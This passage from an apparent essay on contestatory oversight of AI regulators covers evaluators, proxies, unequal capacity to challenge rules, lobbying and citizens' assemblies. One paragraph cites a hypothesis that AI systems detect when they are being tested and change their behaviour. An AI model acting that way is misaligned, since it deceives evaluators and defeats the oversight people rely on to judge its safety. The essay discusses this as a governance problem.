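Whether evaluators would act for the public depends on who controls them. If the company chooses and pays them, and can end their access, they work only by its permission, which is the republican complaint about the kindly master. Confidentiality agreements could also be a problem. Biometric Update reports a proposal by Federico Fusco, of Alfaisal University in Saudi Arabia, that evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest and keep confidential any findings that could help attackers. It is reasonable to keep methods of attack secret,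 but it would be indefensible to conceal a finding that the company had broken its own safety rules.

Nuclear regulation offers a better model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at American power plants, pays them itself and reassigns them after at most seven years so that they do not grow too close to the operator. AI evaluators would be similarly independent if a public body appointed them and they could publish their conclusions without the company's consent. But their role would still be to monitor the company, so to contest a regulator's order they would also need access to the regulator's evidence and standing before whatever forum reviewed the order.

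Access may also be insufficient. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, contrasts trade secrets, where disclosure can solve the problem, with AI systems that detect testing and change their behaviour. An evaluator could see everything the company has on such a system and still misjudge it. Rost offers this as a hypothesis based on six cases that he rated himself, but it is a reason not to treat an evaluator's approval as proof of safety.

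### Contestation by proxy

Special advocates, Ombudspersons and evaluators all contest decisions on behalf of people who cannot see the evidence. Pettit already accepts a good deal of contestation by proxy, since he expects journalists and campaign groups to keep watch for everyone else. But anybody who doubts a newspaper's account of a public document can read the document. When the file is secret, people have to trust the proxy as well as the regulator, so the proxy becomes another official with power over them that they cannot check.

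Rost takes the republican test to be whether affected people have a practical ability to challenge, review and override decisions. It is probably too strict to require that they do these things themselves, which would rule out proxies. People could set the terms on which a proxy acts, as the traveller does for the friend in Pettit's passport example. They would need to know the standard the proxy was enforcing and have a way to send it objections. The proxy would need to be independent of the regulator and able to force a change. People would also need some evidence of its performance, such as published figures on how often its challenges succeed and the release of old files once it is safe to disclose them.

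On these terms, a proxy can stand in for the public on hazard information, though people would have less control than they have over an open decision. The arrangement fails if the standard is secret too, because the proxy would then be deciding what level of danger people should accept, which a security clearance does not qualify anyone to do.

The existing proxies mostly serve people whom an authority has restricted, which is the asymmetry Walters described in American administrative law. AF had a special advocate and Kadi had the Ombudsperson, but the Mothers for Peace had no proxy. If an AI regulator secretly concluded that a model was safe enough to release, nobody with access to the evidence would have the job of arguing against that conclusion.

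## Unequal capacity to contest among firms, states and citizens

The residents who fought the Nuclear Regulatory Commission over Diablo Canyon had an organisation, lawyers and long experience of the plant. Most people affected by a regulator's decision have none of these, and opening the secret files would not provide them. If everyone has the same right to challenge a decision but only a few have the means to use it, those few have most of the control. Pettit requires a legitimate state to give its citizens equal control.

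### What a challenge costs

Most of the costs of a challenge come before anybody reaches a court.

- Somebody has to notice the decision. American federal agencies finalised more than 3,000 rules in 2023, according to Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024), in *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*. A large bank pays people to look out for the ones that affect it, but its customers do not.
- The challenger has to understand the decision, which may depend on engineering or statistics that only specialists can follow.
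- A court challenge requires standing, the right to bring the case. A company that a rule restricts nearly always has it, but people the rule should protect may not. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the US Supreme Court turned away conservationists who hoped to see endangered animals abroad, because they had no definite plans to travel.
- Lawyers and experts charge fees long before a lawsuit. Companies and interest groups can spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on a professionally written comment, according to *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*.
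- A challenge takes time, which can benefit a company if it postpones the cost of obeying a rule. In 1991 the legal scholars Sidney Shapiro and Thomas McGarity calculated that a two-year delay to a workplace safety standard could save an industry enough to pay its lawyers $640 an hour. The workers would spend those two years without the protection.

Suppose a new rule would cost one firm $100 million and be worth $5 to each of 100 million people. The public would gain $500 million, five times the firm's loss. If a lawsuit against the rule costs $2 million, the firm has a financial reason to sue whenever it thinks its chance of winning is above 2 per cent.

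If the firm's chance of winning is one in ten, the lawsuit is worth $10 million to the firm on average and costs the public $50 million. A campaign group that could halve that chance by spending $2 million on lawyers and experts would save the public $25 million. But that is only 25 cents a person, and nobody will spend an afternoon reading the rule for that. Two cents from everyone would cover the group's spending, but collecting it would cost more than two cents a person, and by Olson's logic few people would volunteer to pay.

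The agency would defend its rule in court, so the public would have someone on its side. But officials may prefer to settle, or may weaken the rule before issuing it. And if they decided not to make the rule at all, one of the 100 million people would have to bring a challenge.

### Who comments and who succeeds

Notice and comment leaves a written record, so researchers can study who takes part and what agencies change in response. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 American federal rules from 1994 to 2001. They found that only comments from businesses influenced the final rules, and that businesses had more influence when they submitted a larger share of the comments.

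*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) followed 90 rules that the Environmental Protection Agency issued between 1994 and 2009 to limit toxic air pollution. Each rule covered a different industry, such as boat manufacturing or coke ovens. Law students coded the agency's log of letters, calls and meetings, and then its account of the significant comments and its responses to them.

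| Stage | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the EPA published a proposal (average per rule) | 84 | 0.7 |
| Comments on the proposal (average per rule) | 35 | 2.4 |
| Lawsuits and petitions for reconsideration after the final rule (total for all rules) | 9, plus 7 joint filings | 4, plus 7 joint filings |

Industry sent 81 per cent of the comments, whereas businesses sent about 57 per cent in Yackee and Yackee's sample. Industry commented on every rule, while public interest groups commented on fewer than half. On average, the EPA made changes on 13 of the 22 significant issues that commenters raised about each rule, and 83 per cent of the changes weakened the rule. The agency rejected about a third of the requests to weaken rules and more than half of the requests to strengthen them.

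Environmental groups were active at an earlier stage. Courts had ordered the EPA to issue 73 per cent of these rules by a deadline, probably because such groups had sued. These lawsuits are cheap because the court only has to decide whether the agency missed a date set by Congress. But Wagner and colleagues suspect they can backfire, because an agency in a hurry depends even more on industry for information.

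To see how much money matters, Carpenter and colleagues compared richer organisations with poorer ones of the same kind, because businesses and campaign groups differ in many ways besides wealth. Their working paper covers all 264,709 comments on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. They matched 52,672 of these comments to 5,869 organisations whose wealth they could measure.

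They found that 12 per cent of commercial banks had commented on at least one rule, compared with 2 per cent of credit unions, which belong to their customers, and 0.2 per cent of other non-profits. Banks that commented had on average more than three times the assets of banks that did not. Rich and poor firms can also want different things. Small banks were exempt from a cap on debit card fees but expected it to push down their own fees, and they asked the Federal Reserve for a separate rate. The Fed's officials met individually with Bank of America, JP Morgan and Wells Fargo but with no small bank, and did not grant the request.

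Carpenter and colleagues measured a comment's success by counting the words in phrases of ten or more words that it shared with the final document but that were not in the draft. Richer companies scored higher, apparently because they sent more technical comments. Each additional legal citation was associated with about 14 more shared words. Political donations and spending on registered lobbying explained little of the difference. Non-profits with many volunteers did no better than those with few, so the advantage of wealth was not just that richer organisations spoke for more people.

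Some groups have expertise without paying for it. One of the highest scores went to Occupy the SEC, a group from the Occupy Wall Street protests that persuaded regulators to close a loophole in a rule on banks' investments. But banks have a much stronger incentive to pay for expertise. Libgober and Carpenter (2018), in *Lobbying with Lawyers*, used share prices around the release of Federal Reserve rules to estimate that banks that had commented gained about $7 billion in excess returns. The comments may not have caused all of this gain, since banks probably comment most on rules that matter to them, but even a tiny fraction of it would pay for many lawyers.

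### Information capture

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argues that industry can dominate an honest agency through information capture, which means gaining control over a regulator's decisions by using excessive information and the costs that come with it. Regulatory capture usually refers instead to officials who have become too friendly with an industry or hope to work for it.

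An agency that ignores a serious objection may lose in court, so anyone who might sue has a reason to raise as many points as possible. Nobody has to keep a submission short or easy to follow, which Wagner calls "filter failure". Overworked staff may concede points to get the rule finished. Groups with less money drop out because they can no longer afford to read the growing record, and the agency then hears mainly from the companies that produced most of it. Wagner stresses that this can happen even if officials are determined to resist and the companies aren't trying to manipulate anyone.

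Her argument is uncomfortable for defenders of contestation, because the rights that let people challenge a decision also create the excessive paperwork. The duty to answer comments protects a company with 300 objections at least as well as it protects a small group with one good objection.

Court decisions can also push the main argument over a rule into an earlier and less public stage. A review on Jotwell explains that courts require an agency's published proposal to foreshadow the final rule, so agencies make most of their important decisions before the public can comment. Companies know this, and Wagner and colleagues quote one corporate official who spent about nine months preparing a 300-page draft regulation and explanation to give the EPA before the agency had started its own.

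### Whether the influential comments were better

None of these studies shows that the agencies were wrong to listen. A requirement the EPA dropped may have been impossible to meet, or have cost a great deal for little benefit. An agency official told the political scientist Cary Coglianese that without industry's help the EPA would be "writing rules that are ridiculous", because its staff did not fully understand what they were regulating. Agencies may also propose stricter rules than they want so that they have something to concede.

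The measurements have limits too. Wagner and colleagues could not tell large changes from small ones, and they assumed that industry had asked for any change that weakened a rule. Their coders often disagreed, especially about changes that favoured public interest groups. Carpenter and colleagues counted words in the agencies' explanations as well as in the rules. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with large economic effects, finds that agencies answer legal objections in detail but rarely change policy because of them. A comment full of legal citations might therefore share many words with a long reply that rejects it.

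The most successful comments may not be the most public-spirited. *Comments that Count* (2026) examines letters that listed companies sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission about corporate governance rules. Most of the letters favoured management, and the companies that sent them tended to have weaker governance. The Commission was more likely to cite listed companies' letters and to make matching changes, particularly when the letters favoured management. A company with poorly supervised managers has an obvious reason to argue against a rule on supervising them, though its argument may still be good.

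The best defence of well-funded challengers is that they can expose real mistakes that nobody else would find. The insurers in the airbag case were rich companies, and their lawsuit made the highway safety agency consider an option it had ignored. They also had a financial interest in fewer people being hurt. But companies usually look for mistakes that cost them money and have little reason to report ones that save them money. Even if everything they say is true, a regulator that hears mainly from them will correct rules that are too strict (Pettit's false positives) more reliably than rules that are too weak (his false negatives). The solution is to keep hearing from companies and also pay someone to look for the mistakes they have little reason to report.

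### Poor states at the World Trade Organization

States with the same legal rights also differ in their capacity to use them. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), any member government can complain that another has broken the trade rules, and a panel hears the case. Members have brought more than 600 disputes since 1995, over a third of them by the United States and the European Union. Among the least developed countries, the UN's category for the world's poorest states, only Bangladesh has filed a complaint.

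Some of this difference would exist even if every government had equally good lawyers. In *Is the Use of the WTO Dispute Settlement System Biased?* (1999), Henrik Horn, Petros Mavroidis and Håkan Nordström argued that countries selling more products in more markets will run into more trade barriers, and found that this explained much of the pattern in the early disputes. But a government also has to learn that a barrier exists and pay for the case. Learning of the barrier is easier for governments with large exporters who can collect the evidence.

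The Advisory Centre on WTO Law, which is independent of the WTO, opened in Geneva in 2001 to advise and represent developing countries at subsidised rates. In 2004 its lawyers helped Bangladesh challenge Indian duties on its batteries, and India later removed the duties. In *Developing Countries, Dispute Settlement, and the Advisory Centre on WTO Law* (2010), Chad Bown and Rachel McCulloch found that the Centre had mainly helped existing users of the dispute system bring more cases, and had done less to bring in new users. Subsidised lawyers are little use to a government that has not noticed a breach of trade rules or is afraid to upset a country that gives it aid.

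Lawyers also cannot make a powerful state obey a ruling. Antigua and Barbuda won a WTO case in 2005 against American restrictions on online gambling. Under WTO rules, the winner has to enforce a ruling itself by withdrawing trade benefits from the loser, and in 2007 arbitrators let Antigua suspend up to $21 million a year of its obligations on American intellectual property. That was far too little to put real pressure on the United States, which kept its restrictions. A small state might likewise win a challenge to a decision on AI, and a larger state might ignore the result.

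### Companies in AI rule-making

The European Union's AI Act sets general duties and leaves much of the detail to other documents, including a code of practice that developers of general-purpose AI models can follow to show that they comply. Independent experts led the drafting, nearly 1,000 participants took part, and the European Commission published the final version in July 2025. Companies that build such models also had separate workshops with the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that this gave the companies privileged access. Meta's refusal to sign the code suggests that the companies did not get everything they wanted, but it does not show how much they gained.

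Technical standards may matter more, because a company that follows the official European standards will generally be presumed to meet the Act's matching requirements. Under the Act, two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards. *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* reports that over half the members of their joint committee on AI represent corporate interests, and that some work for Microsoft, Amazon and Huawei. Taking part can also be very expensive. The committee needs corporate engineers' knowledge, but deciding how much error or bias to tolerate is not only a technical matter. The EU helps fund consumer, labour and environmental organisations to take part in standard-setting, but national standards bodies cast the votes.

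Companies can also try to influence politicians before a regulator has anything to decide. Five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the American federal government in 2022, according to The Regulatory Review's *Business Intimidation in the Rulemaking Process*. In 2025 Meta reported spending about $26 million on lobbying about AI and many other subjects, and OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million. These figures are incomplete. *Lawyers as Lobbyists* (Libgober and Carpenter, 2024) explains that exceptions in the disclosure law let many powerful advocates avoid reporting their work by describing it as legal advice.

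Spending on elections has grown faster. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. AI companies are therefore divided, and people who want regulation may benefit from this, but only as long as a rich company agrees with them.

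Carpenter and colleagues found no sign that political spending made companies' comments more successful, but they caution that it may have large effects earlier in the policy process. If a company's allies in the legislature prevent a regulator from being created, the company never has to contest the regulator's decisions.

### Remedies

People who lack money might try to influence a rule through the number of comments they submit, and campaign groups can organise thousands. Allies in Congress seem to help, but *Policy Influence* finds that legislators side disproportionately with business-led coalitions, not with the public interest coalitions that run most mass comment campaigns.

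Carpenter and colleagues think the advantage that matters most is technical and legal skill, which poorer groups could gain through funding for expert help. If agencies respond to the skill itself, this funding should give poorer groups more influence. If agencies respond to technical comments partly because powerful companies send them, it will achieve less. Since the 1980s, California's utilities commission has been able to order a power company to pay the costs of a customer group that contributed substantially to a decision. But the group must cover its costs first, and the commission it is challenging decides whether it deserves repayment.

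Cohen and Suzor think AI companies that want more public participation will probably have to pay the direct costs of people who could not otherwise take part. A company that chooses whom to pay could avoid funding its toughest critics, so a compulsory levy distributed by an independent body would be safer.

A public advocate is an official whose job is to argue for people who are otherwise unrepresented. Many American states have one to represent household customers when utilities ask to raise prices. Wagner suggests appointing advocates where one side is missing from a rule-making. Then 100 million people would not have to organise over $5 each. But an advocate has to decide what those people want, which is easy when they all want lower bills and much harder when they disagree about how much risk to accept from AI. Politicians may also cut the budget of an advocate who embarrasses them.

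Wagner would also have courts defer more to an agency's rule when opposing groups had participated vigorously, and less when one side had dominated. Agencies would then have a reason to seek out the missing side and keep their documents readable. A group could exploit this by staying away and then complaining that the process was unbalanced, so courts would have to ask whether the agency had given it a realistic chance to participate.

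Broader standing would help people such as the conservationists in *Lujan*, but it would do little about the period before a rule is proposed, when participation is most unequal. In the air toxics study, public interest groups took part in 11 of the 20 challenges to finished rules but averaged less than one informal contact per rule with the EPA before it published a proposal. Companies could also use broader standing to bring more lawsuits.

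Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite propose a more ambitious remedy in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Under their scheme, tripartism, a public interest group joins the regulator and the company as a third party. The group can see all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations between the other two, and can sue or prosecute the company on the same terms as the regulator. A trade union could do this for workplace safety, for example. Because the group is present from the start, it knows about a bargain before the regulator publishes it, and its power to go to court gives the regulator a reason to listen.

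The company might still win the group over, or the group might care more about publicity than about the people it represents. Ayres and Braithwaite would let rival groups compete for the role so that a weak or unrepresentative one could lose it. That works only if capable rivals exist. In AI regulation, a group would need security clearance to see hazard information, and it would need engineers to interpret it, whom AI companies can pay far more than the group could.

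## Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls as checks on expert bodies

A public advocate has to guess what millions of unorganised people want from a regulator. A government could instead choose a few hundred of them by lottery, give them time and information, and ask what they want. People can be selected without noticing a decision or hiring a lawyer, so a lottery avoids much of the inequality that affects comments and lawsuits. Some inequality remains because people with insecure jobs or small children find it harder to accept an invitation.

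Political scientists call such a group a mini-public. Conway-Lamb, Chalaye and colleagues define a mini-public as a group of quasi-randomly selected citizens who deliberate and produce recommendations. The best-known kinds are the deliberative poll and the citizens' assembly.

### How polls and assemblies work

The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll in 1988. Organisers survey a random sample of the population and invite its members to an event that usually lasts a weekend. Participants get briefing papers that supporters of rival positions have checked. They discuss the subject in small groups with a moderator and question experts who disagree with one another. At the end they privately answer the original survey questions again, and nobody asks them to reach agreement.

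About 300 people from across Britain took part in the first national deliberative poll, which was held in Manchester in 1994 and dealt with crime. The share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to reduce crime fell from 57 to 38 per cent. This supports Pettit's suspicion that some of the demand for harsher sentences would disappear if people discussed the issue, though it does not show that the new opinions were correct.

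A citizens' assembly usually has 100 to 150 members and meets over several weekends or months. Organisers invite thousands of people by lottery, then hold a second lottery among those who accept. They stratify the second lottery by filling quotas for characteristics such as age, gender, region and education, so that the members resemble the population. International IDEA's *Amazonian climate deliberation* divides an assembly's work into learning, deliberation and decision making. Members draft recommendations together and then vote on them.

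A deliberative poll can estimate what the population would think if everyone had the same information and discussion as the participants. An assembly is better at showing what a varied group of people can accept after listening to each other, and its members can develop proposals that weren't on any questionnaire. Its votes are weaker evidence of public opinion than a poll's results, because members influence one another for months and most of the people invited never came. Quotas can correct for a shortage of young people, but they don't make up for the absence of people who dislike politics.

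Pettit recommends deliberative polls of about 300 people as a counter to lobbies. In his airport example, if each of the 2,000 households near the site counts as one person alongside the million travellers, a random sample of 300 would contain an average of 0.6 neighbours. The neighbours would lose the advantage of being organised, but they might also have nobody in the room to explain what the noise is like, so the organisers would need to call some of them as witnesses.

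Texas used deliberative polls for a similar purpose. Eight electricity companies had to consult their customers about future supply, and between 1996 and 1998 they commissioned polls with Fishkin's help. The share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose on average from 52 to 84 per cent. The state's utility regulators attended and answered questions, and Texas went on to build more wind power than any other state. Tax credits and lobbying by wind developers also contributed, but the polls gave regulators evidence about customers that neither the companies nor environmental groups could credibly have supplied.

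### Whether an assembly should decide

Pettit wants polls to inform governments, but Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, would let randomly chosen citizens govern. In *Open Democracy* (2020) she argues that elections favour people who are ambitious, articulate and well connected, while a lottery gives everyone an equal chance of holding power. She also expects a varied group to solve problems better than a uniform group of clever people, because its members make different mistakes. The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?*, a critical review of her later book *Politics Without Politicians*, quotes her view that electoral democracy is "beyond repair".

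In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that giving an assembly the power to decide would require everyone else to defer to it blindly.

1. Members of an assembly change their minds because of what they learn there.
2. People outside have not learned it, so they cannot tell whether they would have joined the majority or the minority.
3. They did not choose the members and cannot remove them.
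4. If the assembly's decision binds them, they must therefore obey it without knowing whether they have reason to agree.

This is close to the original complaint against expert bodies, with a random sample in place of the experts. The complaint applies even if the sample resembles the public. A retired nurse may trust another retired nurse more than a politician, but the two could still disagree completely about nuclear power.

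Landemore's supporters can reply that people already defer to parliaments and juries, whose work few of them follow. An assembly can also publish its reasons and leave the final decision to a referendum. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended legalising abortion, and 66 per cent of voters agreed the next year. But the public held its own long debate and then made the decision itself, so the Irish case fits Lafont's theory at least as well as Landemore's.

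Lafont would use mini-publics to contest decisions and alert the public. If the informed citizens in a mini-public reject a policy officials have adopted, campaigners can use the result to reopen the argument, and everyone else remains free to disagree. This also answers the criticism in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* that theorists of deliberation replace the "jostle of politics" with cool reasoning, because the mini-public's findings become material for political argument.

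Her approach is better for checking an expert body. An assembly that could make a regulator answer or reconsider would give people more contestatory control without creating another unelected decision-maker. If the assembly could overrule the regulator, it would itself hold power that other people could not control, and its members would go home before anyone could hold them to account. Landemore's approach is more attractive where a question is almost entirely about values, since experts then have no better claim to decide than anyone else. Even there, an elected parliament could adopt the assembly's answer.

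### Four tasks for an assembly

In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) argues that assemblies are good at stating a society's values and judging afterwards whether institutions respected them, but badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed and specialised knowledge. Officials would have to act in an emergency, but within limits an assembly had helped set beforehand.

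**Setting values in advance.** Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on which treatments are worth their cost. In 2002 it set up a Citizens Council of 30 volunteers, whom recruiters chose to reflect the population rather than by lottery. NICE asked them questions such as whether a patient's age should affect access to treatment, and it drew on their answers in its published principles on social value judgments. It did not always follow them. Most of the council thought NICE should sometimes spend more than usual to save an identifiable person in immediate danger, but NICE declined because the money would come from other, unidentified patients. It published that reason, so outsiders could dispute it. Before it had to rule on a particular company, an AI board could similarly ask citizens how much risk of an accident they would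 accept.

**Reviewing a decision.** South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, had promised to cancel two nuclear reactors that the country's regulator had already licensed. In 2017 his government suspended construction and appointed a committee to run a deliberative process. Among the 471 citizens who completed it, support for finishing the reactors rose from 37 to 60 per cent as undecided people made up their minds. The government resumed construction, despite Moon's promise. Participants also favoured less nuclear power in the long run, so the industry had not simply won them over. The state-owned operator estimated that the three-month suspension cost about 100 billion won (nearly $90 million), far more than the event itself cost.

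No well-known citizens' assembly can force an expert regulator to reopen a decision. A standing panel chosen by lot could be given this power. It would receive complaints from the public and select a few, and the regulator would have to reconsider each of those by a deadline and publish its reasons. A tribunal would enforce the deadline. The panel would help people who lack the money or standing to sue, and it could take up a regulator's failure to act. Organised groups would probably flood it with complaints, and members might choose the most upsetting cases over the most important. These risks are tolerable because the panel would only start reviews, not decide their outcomes.

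Most citizens' assemblies dissolve when they report, leaving nobody to object if officials ignore their recommendations. In 2019 the parliament of Ostbelgien, the German-speaking community of Belgium, addressed this by creating a permanent council of 24 citizens, drawn by lot from people who had served in earlier assemblies. Members serve for 18 months, choose subjects for new assemblies and check what politicians do with the recommendations. Parliament has to debate each set of recommendations and explain any that it rejects. But the community has only about 80,000 inhabitants, and citizens there can follow up with politicians far more easily than they could with a national regulator.

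### Uptake and cost

A 2020 OECD review found implementation data for 55 mini-publics and reported that in about three-quarters of these cases the authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations. That share may overstate how often authorities follow recommendations, since those that ignored a mini-public have less reason to keep records. It also counts easy and difficult recommendations equally.

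The French Citizens' Convention on Climate shows how a government can accept an assembly's work and weaken it. President Macron asked 150 citizens how to cut emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels in a socially fair way, and promised to pass on their proposals "without a filter". Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, reports that they made 149 proposals and that most did not become policy in their original form. A 2021 law drew on the proposals but weakened several of the most important. In February 2021, members gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10.

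The convention cost more than €5 million, or over €33,000 per member. Smaller exercises cost much less in total, but digital tools have not made them cheap. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes a €1 million British trial of digital deliberation with two local councils. In Camden, one of the two, more than 1,200 residents answered an opening question and 41 joined the deeper online discussions. A regulator could not afford this for every licence, so it would have to reserve assemblies for general standards and a few disputed decisions.

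### Polls and assemblies on AI

AI companies commissioned several of the largest exercises so far. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The table adds panels that public authorities commissioned.

| Exercise | Commissioned by | Participants | Question | Result and effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public constitution, 2023 | Anthropic, with the Collective Intelligence Project | About 1,000 Americans | What principles should guide Claude? | A test model trained on their principles was less biased in some areas |
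| Community Forum, 2022 | Meta, with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | How should Meta handle harassment in virtual reality? | Advice to Meta |
| Two forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | Meta | More than 1,000 people each time | How should chatbots deal with openness, culture and stored data? | Advice to Meta; in 2023, majorities accepted chatbots that remember past conversations if users know |
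| Citizens' panel on AI, 2024 | Belgian government, during its EU presidency | 60 Belgians | What should Europe do about AI? | Advice to the presidency |
| Panel on Democratic Resilience, 2026 | European Commission | About 150 people from all 27 EU states | How can Europe strengthen democracy, including in its approach to AI? | 23 recommendations |

Participants in Anthropic's exercise had no shared period of briefing and discussion, so it was neither a deliberative poll in Fishkin's sense nor an assembly. The test model shows that public input can change how a system behaves. But Landemore points out that a small internal team, with some outside experts, wrote the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026. In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways of gathering public input. Landemore, who advised that programme, says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support.

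Claudia Chwalisz, who promotes citizens' assemblies, shares Cohen and Suzor's concern that the companies control the questions and need not act on the answers. According to DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*, she adds that some of the companies' methods fall below normal democratic standards, for example by screening out people who know little about AI. This screening is particularly damaging because a main purpose of a lottery is to include people whom nobody would otherwise consult.

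Public bodies that commission assemblies and panels do not necessarily promise more. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports the European Commission's assurance that the 2026 panel's proposals will inform its work, which does not commit it to any specific action. At state level, Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* describes Engaged California, a platform on which a state office is running a public deliberation about AI's effects on work. Zhang's (2024) *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* calls the US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence the first national assembly on governing AI. It was a research team's project, so no regulator had asked for its conclusions.

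Ordinary people are sometimes willing to leave power with experts. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Canadian assemblies on democratic expression recommended a digital services regulator, an ombudsperson's office and more openness about algorithmic decisions. This is some evidence for Pettit's claim that people who disagree about policies can share reasons for giving a decision to an independent body, as long as someone can hear complaints about it.

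### The global assembly and the Citizens' Track

In 2021 a Global Assembly of 100 people, chosen by a worldwide lottery, discussed the climate. The non-profit Iswe Foundation and its partners organise a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly, which first met in January 2026. Democracy Without Borders reports that the assembly's 105 members came from 60 countries and that the lottery slightly favoured the Global South and places most exposed to climate change. They discussed food and climate in 14 three-hour online sessions, according to *Climate and food from a global perspective*. DeSmog's *As the UN General Assembly Turns 80* (2026) said in January that discussions on AI would follow later in the year.

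Campaigners launched the Citizens' Track on AI Governance in Geneva on 7 July 2026, alongside the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. No government commissioned it. The Iswe Foundation published its white paper, and Connected by Data, a British campaign group, is its interim secretariat. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies proposes local assemblies around the world, linked to international negotiations by "docking points" where officials would have to hear and consider the citizens' conclusions. A book of over 80 cases of public participation in AI was also presented at the launch (Connected by Data, *Tim weeknotes*, 2026).

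The Track borrows its design from climate policy. *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* set a target of a million participants by 2028 for a similar scheme. The Citizens' Track on AI is at a much earlier stage. In September 2026 it was still holding workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies, so it has no findings yet for an international body to accept or reject.

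Landemore has a more ambitious plan. AI systems would first consult hundreds of millions of users, people would then deliberate online, and local and national assemblies would lead to a global one that could amend or replace the earlier results. She compares the final text to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce, but governments that flout it face consequences. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue that a global assembly could help rival companies and states slow down together. They compare the rivals to hunters who would all prefer to catch a stag together, but who will each settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave. Each rival therefore needs evidence from a witness they all trust that the others are keeping to the plan. A random group of citizens might be more trustworthy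 than evaluators whom the companies hire, but it would still depend on those evaluators, or others like them, to find out what was happening inside the companies.

### The arithmetic of a world sample

A random sample can be surprisingly small and still estimate a large population's opinion. The usual 95 per cent margin of error for a sample of *n* people, when opinion is evenly divided, is

1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ *n*).

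For a sample of 300 people the margin of error is 5.7 percentage points, so if 50 per cent of the sample favour a halt to some kind of AI training, the figure for the whole population is probably between about 44 and 56 per cent. The margin is 3.1 points for 1,000 people and 9.6 points for an assembly of 105. For a given sample size, it is almost the same for Belgium as for the whole world.

These margins allow only for chance in the draw, not for any differences between people who accept an invitation and those who refuse. They are also too narrow for opinions recorded after discussion, because members of the same small group influence one another.

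A good estimate for the world is not a good estimate for each country in it. The world has roughly 8.3 billion people, and a lottery that gave each of them an equal chance would fill 1,000 places like this:

| Country | Population | Expected members in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1.47 billion | 177 |
| United States | 349 million | 42 |
| Barbados | 283,000 | 0.03 |

The margin of error for the Americans alone would be about 15 points, too wide to support many conclusions. Barbados would have roughly a 3 per cent chance of having any member, and the sample would need over 29,000 people before it could be expected to include one Barbadian. Organisers could reserve a seat for each of the UN's 193 member states, but Barbados would then have about 29 times its proportional share of the assembly. Statisticians can correct for this in a poll by giving the Barbadian's answer less weight, but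 an assembly that votes would have to tell some members that their votes count for less.

A global assembly can show an AI authority what the world's population would probably think of a general standard, but Barbadians, for example, would need another way to contest a decision that affected Barbados. People in small states may therefore have good reason to reject a global assembly as their only means of influence.

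### Framing, secrecy and lack of power

Whoever writes the questions and chooses the speakers can influence an assembly without bribing or threatening anyone. Ter-Minassian notes that some members of the French convention felt experts were steering them. The risk is greater when the experts come from the industry under discussion. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 Americans who would select three constitutions for AI systems after a three-month briefing. Experts from government and industry would prepare the briefing, and the AI companies would supply some of the constitutions. Council members might deliberate sincerely and still choose only among options that suited the companies.

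Organisers can reduce this problem by letting opponents veto misleading briefing material and letting members call their own witnesses. They should also let members reject the question, as Ostbelgien does in effect by letting citizens choose the subjects. If software summarises what participants said, outsiders need to check the summaries too. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* which found that AI models often show more extreme values than the average person in the 88 countries surveyed, and tend to flatten moral differences. A model that summarised a global consultation could change the result after everyone had spoken.

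Secret evidence is harder to deal with, because an authority could not safely give hazard information to a hundred strangers, and security checks that removed some of them would spoil the random selection. The best reply is to let citizens decide in public what level of danger justifies a halt, and have cleared reviewers check whether the secret evidence meets that standard. A later assembly could question the reviewers and compare a series of their decisions. It could not replace them, though, because it would still have to trust their account of the evidence.

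The remaining objection is that officials may ignore an assembly. According to the Global Network Initiative, discussion groups at a Geneva event on participation in AI governance concluded that international forums had given people places to talk but had not shown how their contributions affected the results. An assembly without influence can be worse than none, because officials can cite it as proof that they listened.

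Giving assemblies the final decision would solve this problem but would bring back the one Lafont describes. A better remedy is for the authority to commit, before the lottery, to answer each recommendation publicly by a fixed date and to reconsider any decision the assembly finds unjustified. A permanent citizens' council could then report broken commitments. The council would need a budget that the authority could not cut and an outside body to complain to, which within a state could be a parliament or a court.

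## Whether contestation can replace elections beyond the state

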